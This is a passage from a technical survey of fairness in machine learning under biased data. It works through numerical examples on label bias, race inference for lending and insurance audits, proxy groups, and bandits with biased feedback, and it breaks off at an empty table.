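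Random losses leave true positive rates unchanged, so on the records the best rule has a rate of 0.8 in both groups and satisfies equal opportunity. Refusing all of group B violates the constraint unless the lender also refuses all of group A, which would raise the total recorded error to 0.44. Blum and Stangl prove that the best rule has the fewest recorded errors of all rules that satisfy equal opportunity, under these premises:

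- The best rule approves the same share of each group.
- It has the same error rate in each group.
- Its errors are spread uniformly. In the lender example, everyone it approves has an 80% chance of repaying, and everyone it refuses has a 20% chance.
- Recording errors depend only on a person's group and true outcome, not on other features.
- Group A is large enough, and the features predict well enough, to satisfy two inequalities given below.

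The learner must also have unlimited data and be free to use a different rule for each group.

The proof starts with any pair of rules, one per group, that satisfies the constraint. Suppose a group's rule refuses some people whom the best rule approves and approves others whom the best rule refuses. Correcting both kinds of mistake in the right proportion lowers the recorded error without changing the true positive rate. Eventually only one kind of mistake remains, and the constraint requires it to be equally common in both groups. The recorded error is then a linear function of how common that mistake is, so it is minimized at one end of the range, which means using the best rule, refusing everyone or approving everyone.

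Let r be group B's share of applicants, η the best rule's error rate and ν the share of group B's good outcomes recorded as bad. The model also allows cases to be missing, so let β₁ and β₀ be the shares of group B's good and bad cases that stay in the data. The best rule beats refusing everyone if

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)(1 − 2ν)β₁ − ηβ₀] > 0,

and it beats approving everyone if

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)β₀ − η(1 − 2ν)β₁] > 0.

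For the lender, the left-hand sides are 0.408 and 0.648. When no cases are missing, the second inequality always holds and the first simplifies to 2rν(1 − η) < 1 − 2η. With the lender's values of r and η, this inequality holds for any loss below 100%. It fails if, for example, the groups are equally large, the best rule's error rate is 0.3 and the records lose 90% of group B's good outcomes. The constrained learner then refuses everyone in both groups.

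### Equalized odds and demographic parity

Other constraints can lead to different rules. The table compares them on the lender's records.

| Constraint | Share of A approved | Share of B approved | Total recorded error | Total true error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 0% | 0.230 | 0.290 |
| Equal opportunity | 50% | 50% | 0.236 | 0.200 |
| Demographic parity | 50% | 50% | 0.236 | 0.200 |
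| Equalized odds | 59% | 50% | 0.296 | 0.260 |

Equalized odds excludes the best rule because lost outcomes raise its measured false positive rate in group B to 0.37, compared with 0.20 in group A. No rule for group B can have a false positive rate of 0.20 on these records without a lower true positive rate. Satisfying the constraint with the least loss of accuracy means making the rule for group A worse until its false positive rate is also 0.37. The lender then approves 23% of the people in group A it should refuse and refuses 6% of those it should approve. This closes the measured gap but creates a true gap of 0.17.

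Blum and Stangl conclude that demographic parity also fails, but their model implies that it does not fail when lost labels are the only bias. Label errors don't affect approval rates, so the best rule still satisfies demographic parity on the records. In *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, Sharma and Deshpande (2024) derive a condition for demographic parity that is identical to the condition for equal opportunity when no cases are missing.

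Demographic parity fails when cases are missing. Suppose every label is correct, but half of group B's good borrowers are missing from the training data. True and false positive rates stay the same, so the best rule still satisfies both equal opportunity and equalized odds. But it approves only 40% of the group B applicants in the data. To match group A's 50%, the lender must also approve a sixth of the group B applicants the best rule refuses, which raises the approval rate to 58% among all group B applicants, including those missing from the data. The true error across both groups is then 0.215, compared with 0.200 for the best rule, which unconstrained training would have found.

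### When the premises fail

The next table changes one premise at a time. The records still lose 40% of group B's good outcomes, and these losses are random except in the last row.

| Case | Best possible true error | Without a constraint | With equal opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All premises hold | 0.200 | 0.290 | 0.200 |
| Chances of repaying spread evenly from 0% to 100% | 0.250 | 0.283 | 0.255 |
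| The best rule's error rate in group B is 0.3 | 0.230 | 0.290 | 0.256 |
| The best rule approves only 25% of group B | 0.200 | 0.245 | 0.260 |
| The losses include every good borrower the best rule refuses | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.218 |

In the second row, some applicants are borderline. The best rule approves anyone with at least a 50% chance of repaying. Without a constraint, the learner applies this cutoff in group A but requires a true chance of 83% in group B, because the recorded repayment rate there is only three-fifths of the true rate. The constraint forces a common cutoff. Across both groups, applicants with a true chance q have a recorded repayment rate of 0.7q + 0.3(0.6q) = 0.88q, which reaches 50% when q is about 57%, so the learner sets the cutoff there. The common cutoff removes the difference between the groups but leaves the lender slightly too strict with both.

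In the third row, the features predict repayment less well in group B. The best rule's true positive rate in that group is 0.7, so the constraint excludes the rule. The constrained learner applies the best rule to group B but refuses some people in group A whom it should approve. This is still better than refusing everyone in group B.

The constraint does more harm when the best rule approves different shares of the two groups. If the best rule approves 25% of group B, with an error rate of 0.2, then 35% of the group would repay and the rule approves 20 of every 35 of them. This is a true positive rate of about 0.57, compared with 0.8 in group A, so equal opportunity excludes the best rule even if the records are perfect. To bring group A down to 0.57, the lender refuses 29% of the people it should approve in that group. The total error is higher than without a constraint, although the unconstrained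 rule is much worse for group B because it refuses everyone in the group.

The last row is the case from the earlier audit in which the best rule's measured true positive rate in group B was 1.0. Most of the people this rule approves still have a good outcome on file, so unconstrained training finds it. The constraint excludes the rule because it appears to favour group B. To bring the measured rate down to 0.8, the lender refuses a fifth of the people in group B it should approve, and the group's actual true positive rate falls to 0.64. The constraint therefore harms group B, which the recording errors had already harmed.

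### How far the guarantee extends

Sharma and Deshpande extend the result by looking at what the bias does to each person's recorded chance of a good outcome. If the true chance in group B is q, the recorded chance is

(1 − ν)q / [(1 − c)q + c], where c = β₀/β₁.

This rises with q, so the records still give the correct ranking of people in group B, and only the cutoff is wrong. The most accurate rule under equal opportunity uses one cutoff per group. Recovery therefore means that each cutoff divides its group in the same way as a cutoff at a true chance of 50%.

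With uniform errors, nobody has a true chance between η and 1 − η, so any cutoff in that range works equally well. For this case, Sharma and Deshpande prove that the two inequalities are both necessary and sufficient. They also consider chances that vary from person to person but never fall between δ and 1 − δ. The inequalities then use δ in place of η.

The varying case also requires the best rule to satisfy equal opportunity on the true outcomes. Sharma and Deshpande treat this as a consequence of equal approval and repayment rates, but it is a separate condition. Suppose the best rule approves half of each group, half of each group repays, and the rule errs in 20% of cases in group A and 10% in group B. The true positive rates are then 0.8 in group A and 0.9 in group B, which violates equal opportunity.

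Another extension drops the assumption that nobody is borderline. It compares the constrained classifier with a rule that may abstain for a penalty of δ per case, and abstaining is best when the chance of a positive outcome lies between δ and 1 − δ. If this rule satisfies equal opportunity on the cases it decides and the inequalities hold, the constrained classifier makes the same decisions on those cases. The guarantee doesn't cover the cases where the rule abstains, which a lender might want a person to decide.

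A further theorem covers any family of rules, including families too simple to express the best cutoffs. It requires the most accurate rule in the family to be fair and to remain the most accurate after small distortions of everyone's chances, where ε limits the size of the distortions. For lost labels alone, ε must be at least rν, which is 0.12 for the lender. All these extensions still assume that the rule to be recovered is fair on the true data.

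### Correcting the labels directly

If the lender assumes that both groups repay at the same rate, it doesn't need a fairness constraint to estimate what share of group B's good outcomes is missing from the records. The recorded rates are 50% and 30%, so the records include 30/50, or 60%, of group B's good outcomes. A true repayment chance of 50% then appears as 30%, and the lender can approve anyone in group B whose chance appears higher than 30%. This gives the right cutoff even when some applicants are borderline, but it still requires recording errors to be unrelated to the features.

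*Tuning Fairness by Marginalizing Latent Target Labels* (Kehrenberg, Chen and Quadrianto, 2018) builds this kind of correction into training. The model predicts an unobserved target label, then converts the prediction into a probability for the recorded label. The user supplies a target rate of good outcomes for each group, because these rates cannot be estimated from the biased data. If the target for group B is 50%, the conversion correctly multiplies the predicted chance by 0.6. If the target is 40%, it multiplies by 0.75, and the lender would require a true chance of 62.5%.

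Reweighting relies on the same outside knowledge. Blum and Stangl give more weight to each recorded good outcome in group B, so that the group's ratio of good to bad outcomes matches group A's. For the lender, the weight is 7/3. Among the people the best rule approves, this raises the ratio of good to bad outcomes from 0.24:0.26 to 0.56:0.26, so the trained rule approves them too. Among those the best rule refuses, the weighted ratio is 0.14:0.44, so the trained rule still refuses them.

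With borderline applicants, this weight produces the correct cutoff of 50% only because half of each group repays. If 70% repaid, the cutoff in group B would be 39%. Reweighting can also fail when some good outcomes are recorded as bad and some bad cases are missing from the records. Blum and Stangl give an example in which these two biases cancel in the group's overall rate of good outcomes. A quarter of the group is truly good, half of the good outcomes are recorded as bad, and two-thirds of the bad cases are missing. A quarter of the remaining cases are recorded as good, so the weight is 1 and reweighting has no effect. But the truly good people now have as many bad outcomes on file as good ones, so approving them no longer reduces training error. The equal opportunity constraint still works if group A is large enough.

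*Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning* (Jiang and Nachum, 2019) derives weights from a different account of the bias. It assumes that people who assign labels try to be accurate, so the recorded labels are as close as possible to the true ones for a given amount of bias. If closeness is measured by KL divergence and bias by demographic parity, the recorded odds of a good outcome equal the true odds times a constant for each group. Weighting the cases by group and label can reverse this change exactly. The paper's algorithm adjusts the weights and retrains the classifier until the classifier satisfies the chosen fairness criterion.

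The errors made by the lender's clerks don't fit this assumption. They multiply the odds by 0.23 (from 4 to 0.92) for applicants with an 80% chance, but by 0.55 for applicants with a 20% chance. Missing cases would change the odds by a constant factor, so a method designed for biased labels can amount to a correction for a biased sample.

Jiang and Nachum changed 20% of the training labels in a set of handwritten digits to "2" and measured accuracy against the true labels. Accuracy was 88.2% with ordinary training, 94.1% with a constrained method and 96.2% with their weighting method, compared with 97.9% when training on the true labels. The algorithm used the fact that about 10% of the digits were really twos. Their tests on standard fairness datasets measured errors against the recorded labels. On the Adult income data, enforcing demographic parity raised this error from 14.2% to 16.5%,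 but this doesn't show whether the predictions moved closer to the truth or further away.

### Two views of the same records

All these corrections depend on whether the groups really differ. In *On the (im)possibility of fairness* (2016), Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian separate the qualities a decision should depend on from the data used to measure them, and describe two opposing assumptions about how the data relate to the qualities. Under "what you see is what you get", the data reflect those qualities closely. Under "we're all equal", the groups are essentially the same in those qualities, so differences between them in the data come from the measurement.

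The lender's records fit both assumptions, but the consequences of a constraint differ.

| What is true of group B | Total true error without a constraint | Total true error with equal opportunity |
|---|---|---|
| 30% repay, and the records are accurate | 0.230 | 0.236 |
| 50% repay, and the records lose 40% of good outcomes | 0.290 | 0.200 |

If the records are accurate, the constraint raises the error by 0.006, and 52% of the people approved under it in group B default. If the records are biased, it lowers the error by 0.09. A lender unsure which is true might therefore accept the constraint, because the possible increase in error is much smaller than the possible reduction. This reasoning would fail if the recorded repayment rate in group B were 10%, because the constraint would then raise the error by 0.102 if the records are accurate and still lower it by only 0.09 if they are biased.

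### What the records can rule out

In *How to be fair?*, Favier, Calders and colleagues (2024) ask when biased data could have come from a fair world. They assume that errors depend only on a person's group and true outcome. If the groups' true rates of good outcomes are equal and only the labels contain errors, the data limit what that shared rate can be.

In the lender example, the people in group B with the best prospects have a recorded repayment rate of 48%. If good borrowers are more likely than bad ones to be recorded as good, at least 48% of good outcomes must be recorded as good, so the true repayment rate in group B is at most 0.30/0.48, or 62.5%. The same argument for bad outcomes gives a minimum of 20.5%. For group A, the range is 37.5% to 62.5%. The ranges overlap, so the records are consistent with equal true repayment rates in the two groups.

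The records would not be consistent with equal true repayment rates if some type of applicant in group B had a recorded rate of 90% while the group's overall recorded rate remained 30%. The records would then have to include at least 90% of group B's good outcomes, so the group's true rate could be at most 33%, which is below group A's minimum. In an example by Favier and colleagues, a shared true rate would have to be 71% for men but between 27% and 41% for women, so random label errors cannot explain the gap. This doesn't prove that the groups differ, because the errors might depend on features or cases might be missing. If good and bad cases can go missing at different rates in each group, any set of records is compatible with equal rates.

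Favier and colleagues also test another version of equality, which they also call "We're All Equal". It requires people with the same features to have the same chance of a good outcome whatever their group, but allows the groups' overall rates to differ. If this holds, label errors make the recorded chances in one group a linear function of those in the other, while missing cases make the two groups' recorded odds proportional. Data with at least three types of applicant can contradict either pattern.

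These tests require the exact recorded chance for every type of person, which a finite dataset can only estimate. Passing a test also leaves many possible corrections. For the lender, any common repayment rate from 37.5% to 62.5% fits the records, and each rate implies a different amount of bias.

### Tests with known bias

Researchers can check the theory by creating fair data and adding bias themselves. Favier and colleagues describe such an experiment by Wick and co-authors (2019). As label bias increased, models trained to reduce the gap in approval rates predicted the original labels better than an unconstrained model did. When the researchers removed cases instead of biasing labels, those models overcorrected, except for one that measured the gap on a separate, unbiased sample, which did not need labels.

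Favier and colleagues prove why the others overcorrected. If missing cases make one group look worse and leave the other unchanged, even the original fair model shows a gap between the groups' average predictions on the remaining data, unless the features carry no information about the outcome. Forcing that gap to zero therefore moves the model away from the fair one.

Favier and colleagues' own experiments on artificial data, averaged over ten runs, gave similar results for a method that penalises group differences during training. It performed best of the methods tested under label bias but struggled when cases were missing. Reweighting, which should have corrected for missing cases, did worse than expected. They have no theoretical explanation, but suspect that the random forests they trained respond only weakly to weights. In both sets of experiments, the researchers built equal rates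 of good outcomes into the original data, so the results don't show how often those rates are equal in practice.

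## Guessing group membership when it is not recorded

A fairness constraint compares groups, so the data must show who belongs to which group. US law forbids lenders from discriminating by race but, except for mortgages, generally bars them from asking applicants their race. Auditors therefore guess each applicant's group. This makes the fairness measure itself a proxy, even if every recorded outcome is correct.

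### From a name and an address to a probability

The best-known American method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), combines two sets of census figures. One gives the racial make-up of people with a given surname s, and the other gives the share of each racial group r that lives in a given area g. Bayes' rule then gives

P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) · P(g | r) / [sum over all groups r′ of P(r′ | s) · P(g | r′)].

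Suppose 60% of people with an applicant's surname belong to group A and 40% to group B, but members of B are four times as likely as members of A to live in the applicant's neighbourhood. The weights are 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for A and 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 for B, so the applicant has a 27% chance of belonging to A and a 73% chance of belonging to B.

The formula assumes that surname and address are unrelated among people of the same race. Relatives who share a name and live near each other violate this assumption. A later version, BIFSG, also uses first names and makes a similar assumption about them.

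An auditor can use these probabilities in two ways. Thresholding assigns people to a group if their probability of belonging to it exceeds a cutoff, such as 50% or 80%, and leaves out anyone who doesn't exceed the cutoff for any group. Weighting counts everyone partly in each group, so the applicant above counts as 0.27 of a member of A and 0.73 of a member of B.

*Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) reports that BISG supported a $98 million fine against a car-loan company. The case was controversial, partly because earlier studies had found that the method exaggerated racial gaps.

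### Random mistakes shrink the gap

Suppose a lender approves 60% of group A and 40% of group B, a true gap of 20 points. An auditor assigns every applicant to a group, and a fifth of each inferred group really belongs to the other one. Suppose also that these mistakes are unrelated to the lender's decisions, so that within each true group the lender approves misplaced people as often as everyone else. The measured approval rates are then

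inferred A: 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 40% = 56%

inferred B: 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 40% = 44%.

The measured gap is 12 points. In general, if a share u of inferred group A and a share v of inferred group B are wrong, subtracting one rate from the other gives

measured gap = (1 − u − v) × true gap.

For any guess better than chance, u + v is less than 1, so the measured gap has the same sign as the true gap. A constraint that equalises approval rates between the inferred groups therefore also equalises them between the true groups. But a constraint that tolerates a measured gap of 3 points allows a true gap of 5 points.

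The shares u and v can be large even if the guess is usually right. Suppose a method correctly identifies 90% of each group, but only 10% of applicants belong to B. Among 1,000 applicants, it puts 90 members of B and 90 members of A in inferred group B, so half of that inferred group actually belongs to A. A true gap of 20 points would appear as about 10.

*Weak Proxies are Sufficient and Preferable for Fairness with Missing Sensitive Attributes* (Zhu, Yao and colleagues, 2022) gives an upper bound on the difference between the measured gap and the true one. When mistakes in guessing group membership are unrelated to decisions, the error is at most the true gap times (u + v). For the lender, this is 20 × 0.4 = 8 points, which is exactly the amount lost. The general bound adds a term for mistakes that depend on the decision. This term can be positive even when the true gap is zero, so a lender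 that treats both groups equally may appear to discriminate.

### When mistakes depend on the decision

Suppose groups A and B each have 100 applicants, and the auditor guesses each applicant's group from their address. The first neighbourhood has 80 applicants from A and 20 from B, and the second has 20 from A and 80 from B. The auditor assigns everyone in the first neighbourhood to A and everyone in the second to B. In every row of the table, the lender approves 60 members of A and 40 members of B, so the true gap is 20 percentage points.

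| Approvals among the 20 misplaced members of A | Approvals among the 20 misplaced members of B | Measured rates, A and B | Gap with thresholding | Gap with weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 8 | 56% and 44% | 12 | 7.2 |
| 15 | 5 | 50% and 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 15 | 70% and 30% | 40 | 24 |

The first row is the random case. In the second row, the lender approves 56% of A and 25% of B in the first neighbourhood, and 75% of A and 44% of B in the second neighbourhood. It favours A in both, but the audit finds no gap because the lender approves half of the applicants in each neighbourhood. In the third row, members of B do slightly better than their neighbours from A, but the audit reports twice the true gap because the lender approves far more people in the first neighbourhood.

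Zhu and colleagues found a similar failure with COMPAS, the reoffending score from the earlier audits. They trained models on the COMPAS data and guessed defendants' race from their last names. Some measured gaps were about 0.02 when the true gaps exceeded 0.10. The guesses also made random forests look fairer than decision trees, although the decision trees were fairer.

Chen and colleagues give conditions under which thresholding exaggerates a gap in approval rates:

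- Within each inferred group, the lender approves members of the disadvantaged group at least as often as members of the advantaged group.
- The lender approves correctly placed members of the advantaged group at least as often as that group's other members.
- The lender approves correctly placed members of the disadvantaged group at most as often as that group's other members.

At least one of these comparisons must be strict. If they are all reversed, thresholding understates the gap, and if they conflict, it can overstate or understate it. In the paper's simplest example, a lender approves everyone in a rich neighbourhood and nobody in a poor one. The rich neighbourhood contains 70% of the advantaged group and 30% of the other group, so the true gap is 40 points, but thresholding gives 100.

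Chen and colleagues then used about 17 million US mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012, which include self-reported race, and guessed race from the applicant's census tract alone. Thresholding exaggerated the approval gaps between white applicants and both Black and Hispanic applicants, mainly because lenders approved Black and Hispanic applicants less often in tracts where their own group predominated than elsewhere. Higher cutoffs increased the error, and raising the cutoff from 50% to 90% increased the share of applicants left out from 6.5% to 63%. But a low cutoff isn't reliably better, because its smaller error came from two larger errors that partly cancelled.

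Weighting understated the same gaps. Chen and colleagues prove that weighting gives the correct gap if the lender's decisions are unrelated to race among people for whom the guess uses the same information, such as the same address. In the example with the rich and poor neighbourhoods, it gives the correct gap of 40 points. But in most of the mortgage data, lenders approved white applicants more often than their Black or Hispanic neighbours, so the true gap lay between the two estimates. This is not guaranteed, and in the first row of the table both estimates are too low.

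### Inferred race in regression audits

Many audits use regression to compare people of different races while holding factors such as age constant. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, tested how using inferred race affects such an audit. In 2023, Colorado's insurance regulator proposed an audit of this kind for life insurers that required inferring race with BIFSG.

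They combined the records of 1,851,858 North Carolina voters, including self-reported race, with car insurance prices in 100 ZIP codes. They assigned each voter the average monthly premium for a standard driver of the same age and gender in the same ZIP code, and used BIFSG to infer each voter's race. The table shows how many more dollars per month each group paid than white voters.

| Group | Self-reported race | Effect of mixing groups alone | Inferred race | Self-reported race, with controls | Inferred race, with controls |
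|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 2.66 | 1.71 | 3.42 | 1.74 | 2.27 |
| Hispanic | 3.55 | 2.52 | 3.32 | 1.08 | 1.14 |
| Asian | 2.04 | 1.68 | 1.77 | 1.18 | 1.18 |

The mixing column compares the inferred groups after replacing each person's premium with the average for their true group. This shows the effect of the shrinkage formula, extended to several groups. Among the people inferred to be Black, 22% were white, and among those inferred to be white, 11% were Black. Mixing alone would reduce the gap between Black and white voters by about a third.

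But the audit with inferred race overstated that gap by 29%. Even with controls for age, gender and the ZIP code's income, poverty and unemployment, the overstatement was 31%. The errors in inferred race varied with the racial make-up of the ZIP code and were related to the part of the premium that race did not explain. Such a relationship is likely in these data because premiums differ only by ZIP code, age and gender, and BIFSG also uses location. The distortion might be smaller for an insurer's own prices, which also depend on driving history.

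Without self-reported race, an auditor couldn't tell whether an estimated gap was larger or smaller than the true one. Xin and colleagues therefore recommend treating audits based on guessed race as a diagnostic, not a definitive measure of discrimination. They also suggest that a trusted third party could hold the demographic data and run the comparison without sharing it with insurers.

### Correcting the gap with weak guesses

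If an auditor knows the error rates u and v, and mistakes in guessing group membership are unrelated to decisions, the auditor can recover the true gap by dividing the measured gap by (1 − u − v). Zhu and colleagues show how to estimate the error rates without knowing anyone's true group, by comparing three separate guesses for each person.

Suppose there are two groups, A and B, and the three guesses have the same error rates. The three unknowns are the size of group B and the error rate in each true group. For each person, the number of guesses that are B ranges from zero to three. The frequencies of these four counts add up to 1, so they provide three independent numbers, enough to solve for the unknowns. Two guesses would provide only two numbers. The calculation requires each guess to be better than chance and the guesses' errors to be independent among people in the same true group.

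Repeating the calculation separately for approved and refused people avoids having to assume that mistakes in the guesses are unrelated to decisions. The guesses can also be poor, which Zhu and colleagues consider an advantage because weak guesses reveal less about each person. In one test, they randomly reversed 40% of an accurate model's guesses, which reduced its accuracy to 58%. But three such guesses together reveal more than one does, so the privacy protection is weaker than the 58% suggests.

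In the COMPAS test, three models guessed race from names with an average accuracy of 69%. Using the guesses directly gave estimates of the gap in positive decisions that were off by 41% to 51% of its true size, depending on the scoring model. The error was 58% to 67% with weighting and 11% to 31% with the correction. The corrected figures use one set of error rates for everyone, so they again assume that mistakes in guessing race are unrelated to decisions. Using separate error rates gave larger errors, probably because the three models all relied on names and their mistakes were therefore not independent.

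### Training with guessed groups

Guessed groups can also replace the true ones in a training constraint. Gupta, Cotter and colleagues ran an early test of this idea at Google in *Proxy Fairness* (2018). They adjusted trained classifiers to improve fairness between substitute groups, then measured fairness between the true groups. Most of their tests used "accurate coverage", which requires the share of positive predictions in each group to match the share of positive labels.

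| True groups | Substitute groups | Coverage error before | With substitute groups | With true groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business size | Number of photos posted by users | 9.28 | 6.63 | 0.31 |
| Race (Adult income data) | Gender | 3.73 | 2.23 | 2.14 |
| 16 world regions | Whether a business belongs to a chain | 4.49 | 4.14 | 2.57 |

Surprisingly, gender worked almost as well as race itself. This may be because the original model made too many or too few positive predictions for everyone, so correcting it for any set of groups would help. A single adjustment for the whole population would have tested this explanation, but the experiments did not include one. For equal opportunity, however, using gender barely reduced the error between racial groups, from 8.66 to 8.53, while using race reduced it to 4.71.

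Gupta and colleagues also show that a poor proxy for group membership can make both fairness and accuracy worse. The danger is greatest when no classifier satisfies both the proxy fairness constraint and the true one. Even if the proxy's errors are unrelated to the original classifier's decisions, training can change the classifier so that they become related. A proxy is therefore safe for training only if it gives the right comparison between groups for every classifier the learner might choose.

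Diana, Gill and colleagues (2022), in *Multiaccurate Proxies for Downstream Fairness*, train the guess to meet this requirement. One organisation has data that include group membership and uses them to build a function ẑ, which gives each person a number based on their features. Other organisations then use ẑ in place of the true membership z, which is 1 for members of the group and 0 for everyone else. To compare error rates, let e_h be 1 for each person whom rule h classifies wrongly and 0 for everyone else. For every rule h in a chosen family and every group, ẑ must satisfy

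| E[z · e_h] / E[z] − E[ẑ · e_h] / E[ẑ] | ≤ α.

The first fraction is the group's true error rate, and the second is the estimate from ẑ. This property, called multiaccuracy, requires ẑ to be right on average over the people each rule gets wrong or, for demographic parity, over the people each rule approves. It doesn't require ẑ to identify anyone's group correctly.

Each group's estimated error rate is within α of its true one, so the estimated gap between two groups is within 2α of the true gap. If a learner reduces the estimated gap to zero, the true gap is guaranteed to be at most 2α. The condition covers every rule in the family, so the learner can't find one that exploits a larger mistake in ẑ.

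The two neighbourhoods with an 80:20 split show how this can work with an imprecise guess. Here, ẑ for group A is 0.8 in the first neighbourhood and 0.2 in the second. A rule that approves only the first neighbourhood approves 80% of A and 20% of B, and calculating the rates with ẑ gives exactly those figures. The calculated rates are also exact for any other rule based only on the neighbourhood, even though assigning people to the likelier group would misplace a fifth of them.

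Diana and colleagues train ẑ by alternating between two steps, much as Agarwal and colleagues do to train a fair classifier. One step searches for the rule whose errors ẑ estimates worst, and the other refits ẑ with a penalty for that mistake. With enough rounds, this produces a suitable ẑ for the training data, provided that one of the functions available for ẑ, or a mixture of them, satisfies the condition exactly. The true probability of group membership given a person's features always satisfies the condition for demographic parity, and it satisfies the condition for error rates if group membership and the outcome are unrelated among people with the same features.

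The guarantee applies only to the population that supplied the training data and to rules in the chosen family. If a lender also uses an interview score that was not among the features, ẑ may give the wrong gap for its decisions. This can happen in the second row of the neighbourhood table, where the lender favours A within each neighbourhood but a ẑ based only on addresses shows no gap.

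## Bandits whose feedback is biased against a group

A bandit algorithm that has data on everyone's group can still treat one group badly when the rewards it receives understate how good that group's members are. An early fairness rule for bandits does not prevent this. Later algorithms can, but each relies on an assumption about how the bias works, and correcting the bias often slows learning.

### Never favouring a worse applicant

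In Joseph and colleagues' rule, each action stands for an applicant. The learner may choose one applicant with a higher probability than another only if the first has a higher average reward. With probability at least 1 − δ, this must hold for every pair of applicants in every round, including the early rounds, when the learner has almost no data.

The best policy satisfies the rule, since it always chooses the applicant with the highest average reward and breaks ties at random. An ordinary learner often violates it. For example, an upper confidence bound algorithm may choose an applicant only because it has little data about them, even if they are worse than the others.

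A fair learner has to choose two applicants equally often until the data show which is better. Suppose it has these confidence intervals for the average rewards of four applicants:

0.20–0.40, 0.35–0.55, 0.50–0.70 and 0.65–0.85.

The fourth applicant is clearly better than the first, but the learner cannot favour the fourth yet. Doing so would give at least one pair of neighbours in the list different probabilities of being chosen, which the learner could not justify because their intervals overlap. The algorithm of Joseph and colleagues therefore chooses at random among all applicants connected by a chain of overlapping intervals to the one with the highest upper bound. When the chain breaks, the algorithm permanently drops everyone below the break.

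Long chains take many rounds to break. With K actions, the algorithm's regret is at most of order √(K³T), ignoring a logarithmic factor, compared with √(KT) without the rule. The regret per round becomes small only after about K³ rounds, which is a million rounds for 100 actions. Joseph and colleagues prove that on some problems, every fair algorithm loses a constant amount per round for a number of rounds proportional to K³.

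When rewards depend on applicants' features, how much the fairness rule slows learning depends on the kind of function the learner has to fit. The slowdown is moderate if the reward is a linear function of the features. If the features are yes-or-no facts and the reward depends on a particular combination of them all being present, any fair algorithm may need exponentially many rounds before its regret per round starts to fall, although the problem is easy without the fairness rule.

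*Attack-Resistant Uniform Fairness for Linear and Smooth Contextual Bandits* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) studies a stricter fairness rule, which must hold for every possible context and not only for those that occur. In the paper's linear setting, with a fixed set of actions and randomly drawn contexts, the rule raises the lowest achievable regret from order log T to order log² T. The paper also shows that someone who slightly manipulates the rewards can cause many unfair choices without changing the order of the regret. If two actions are almost equally good, favouring the worse one loses little reward, so a check on regret would not reveal the unfairness.

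The averages in the rule are averages of r, the reward the learner receives. If that reward is a biased assessment, the learner may confidently favour a worse applicant, which satisfies the rule for r but violates it for r*.

### Two actions and one bias

A small example shows how this happens and what it takes to correct it. It uses the model of Gaucher, Carpentier and Giraud (2022), in *The price of unfairness in linear bandits with biased feedback*. Each action has features x and a known group z, which is +1 or −1. The learner receives

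y = xγ + zω + noise,

but the true reward is only xγ. The unknown coefficient γ converts features into true reward, and the unknown bias ω raises the feedback for one group and lowers it for the other. The noise averages zero and has variance 1.

Suppose there is one feature, γ = 1 and ω = 0.1.

| Action | Feature x | Group z | True reward | Average feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | +1 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
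| 2 | 0.6 | −1 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

An ordinary bandit algorithm learns that the first action has the higher average feedback and settles on it. Its proxy regret per round falls towards zero, but it keeps losing 0.1 per round in true reward.

A learner that knows the form of the model can do better, because γ appears in both averages:

0.5γ + ω = 0.6

0.6γ − ω = 0.5.

Adding the equations gives 1.1γ = 1.1, so γ = 1 and ω = 0.1. After removing the bias, the learner correctly ranks the second action higher.

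If the actions had unrelated true rewards μ₁ and μ₂, the equations would be μ₁ + ω = 0.6 and μ₂ − ω = 0.5. Two equations cannot determine three unknowns. The first action is better if ω = 0 and the second is better if ω = 0.1, and no amount of feedback on these two actions would show which value is right.

The shared γ supplies the missing equation, but it also assumes that two actions with the same features have the same true reward whatever their group. The learner therefore treats any difference in feedback that the features cannot explain as bias. The feedback of 0.6 and 0.5 would also fit a world without bias in which each unit of the feature adds 1.2 to the true reward in the first group and 0.83 in the second. The first action would then be better, and the correction would cause the loss of 0.1 per round that it is meant to prevent.

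### Assuming that the groups are equal on average

In *Group Fairness in Bandits with Biased Feedback*, Schumann, Lang and colleagues (2022) let every action have its own coefficients, so the learner cannot infer anything about one action from another. They get the missing equation instead by assuming that the average true reward is the same in both groups, which is the bandit version of the "we're all equal" assumption behind fairness constraints on biased labels.

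Their running example is a lender that receives four applications in each round, from a younger woman, an older woman, a younger man and an older man. The lender funds one of them and sees the down payment. This early reward is biased against men, whereas the final repayment, which the lender learns much later, is not. For an applicant with features x, the average feedback is

βᵢ · x for a group without bias, and βᵢ · x + ψ · x for the group with bias.

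The coefficients βᵢ give the true reward of action i, and the group's coefficients ψ let the bias vary with an applicant's features.

The algorithm, called GroupFairTopInterval, works as follows:

- In round t, it chooses an action at random with probability 1/t^(1/3).
- Otherwise, it predicts each action's feedback from that action's past results.
- It also fits one prediction for each group as a whole, using the results of all the group's actions.
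- For each action in the biased group, it subtracts that group's prediction and adds the other group's.
- It adds margins for the uncertainty in these predictions and chooses the action with the highest total.

The correction compares applicants in the biased group with their own group's average. An applicant whose predicted feedback is 0.2 above the biased group's average gets the same score as an applicant in the other group who is 0.2 above that group's average.

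Schumann and colleagues prove that the true regret over T rounds grows at most like T^(2/3), ignoring a logarithmic factor and terms that grow more slowly. The bound increases with the number of actions and features, and is larger when the contexts vary too little to separate the effects of different features. Random exploration alone accounts for the growth rate. On average, the algorithm explores at random about 150 times in the first 1,000 rounds and about 15,000 times in the first million, and it may lose a fixed amount each time. They do not show that every algorithm must lose this much.

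The guarantee depends on the groups having equal true averages. *Group Fairness in Bandit Arm Selection* (Schumann, Lang and colleagues, 2020), an earlier version of the paper with full proofs, shows that the group predictions converge to the groups' average feedback. The correction therefore removes the whole difference between the groups, including any part that isn't caused by bias.

Suppose group A has two actions with average feedback of 0.5 and 0.8, and group B has two with 0.2 and 0.7. The group averages are 0.65 and 0.45, so the correction adds 0.2 to group B's scores, which become 0.4 and 0.9. The algorithm then chooses the second action in group B, while an ordinary bandit would choose the second action in group A.

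| What is true of group B | Loss per round without correction | Loss per round with correction |
|---|---|---|
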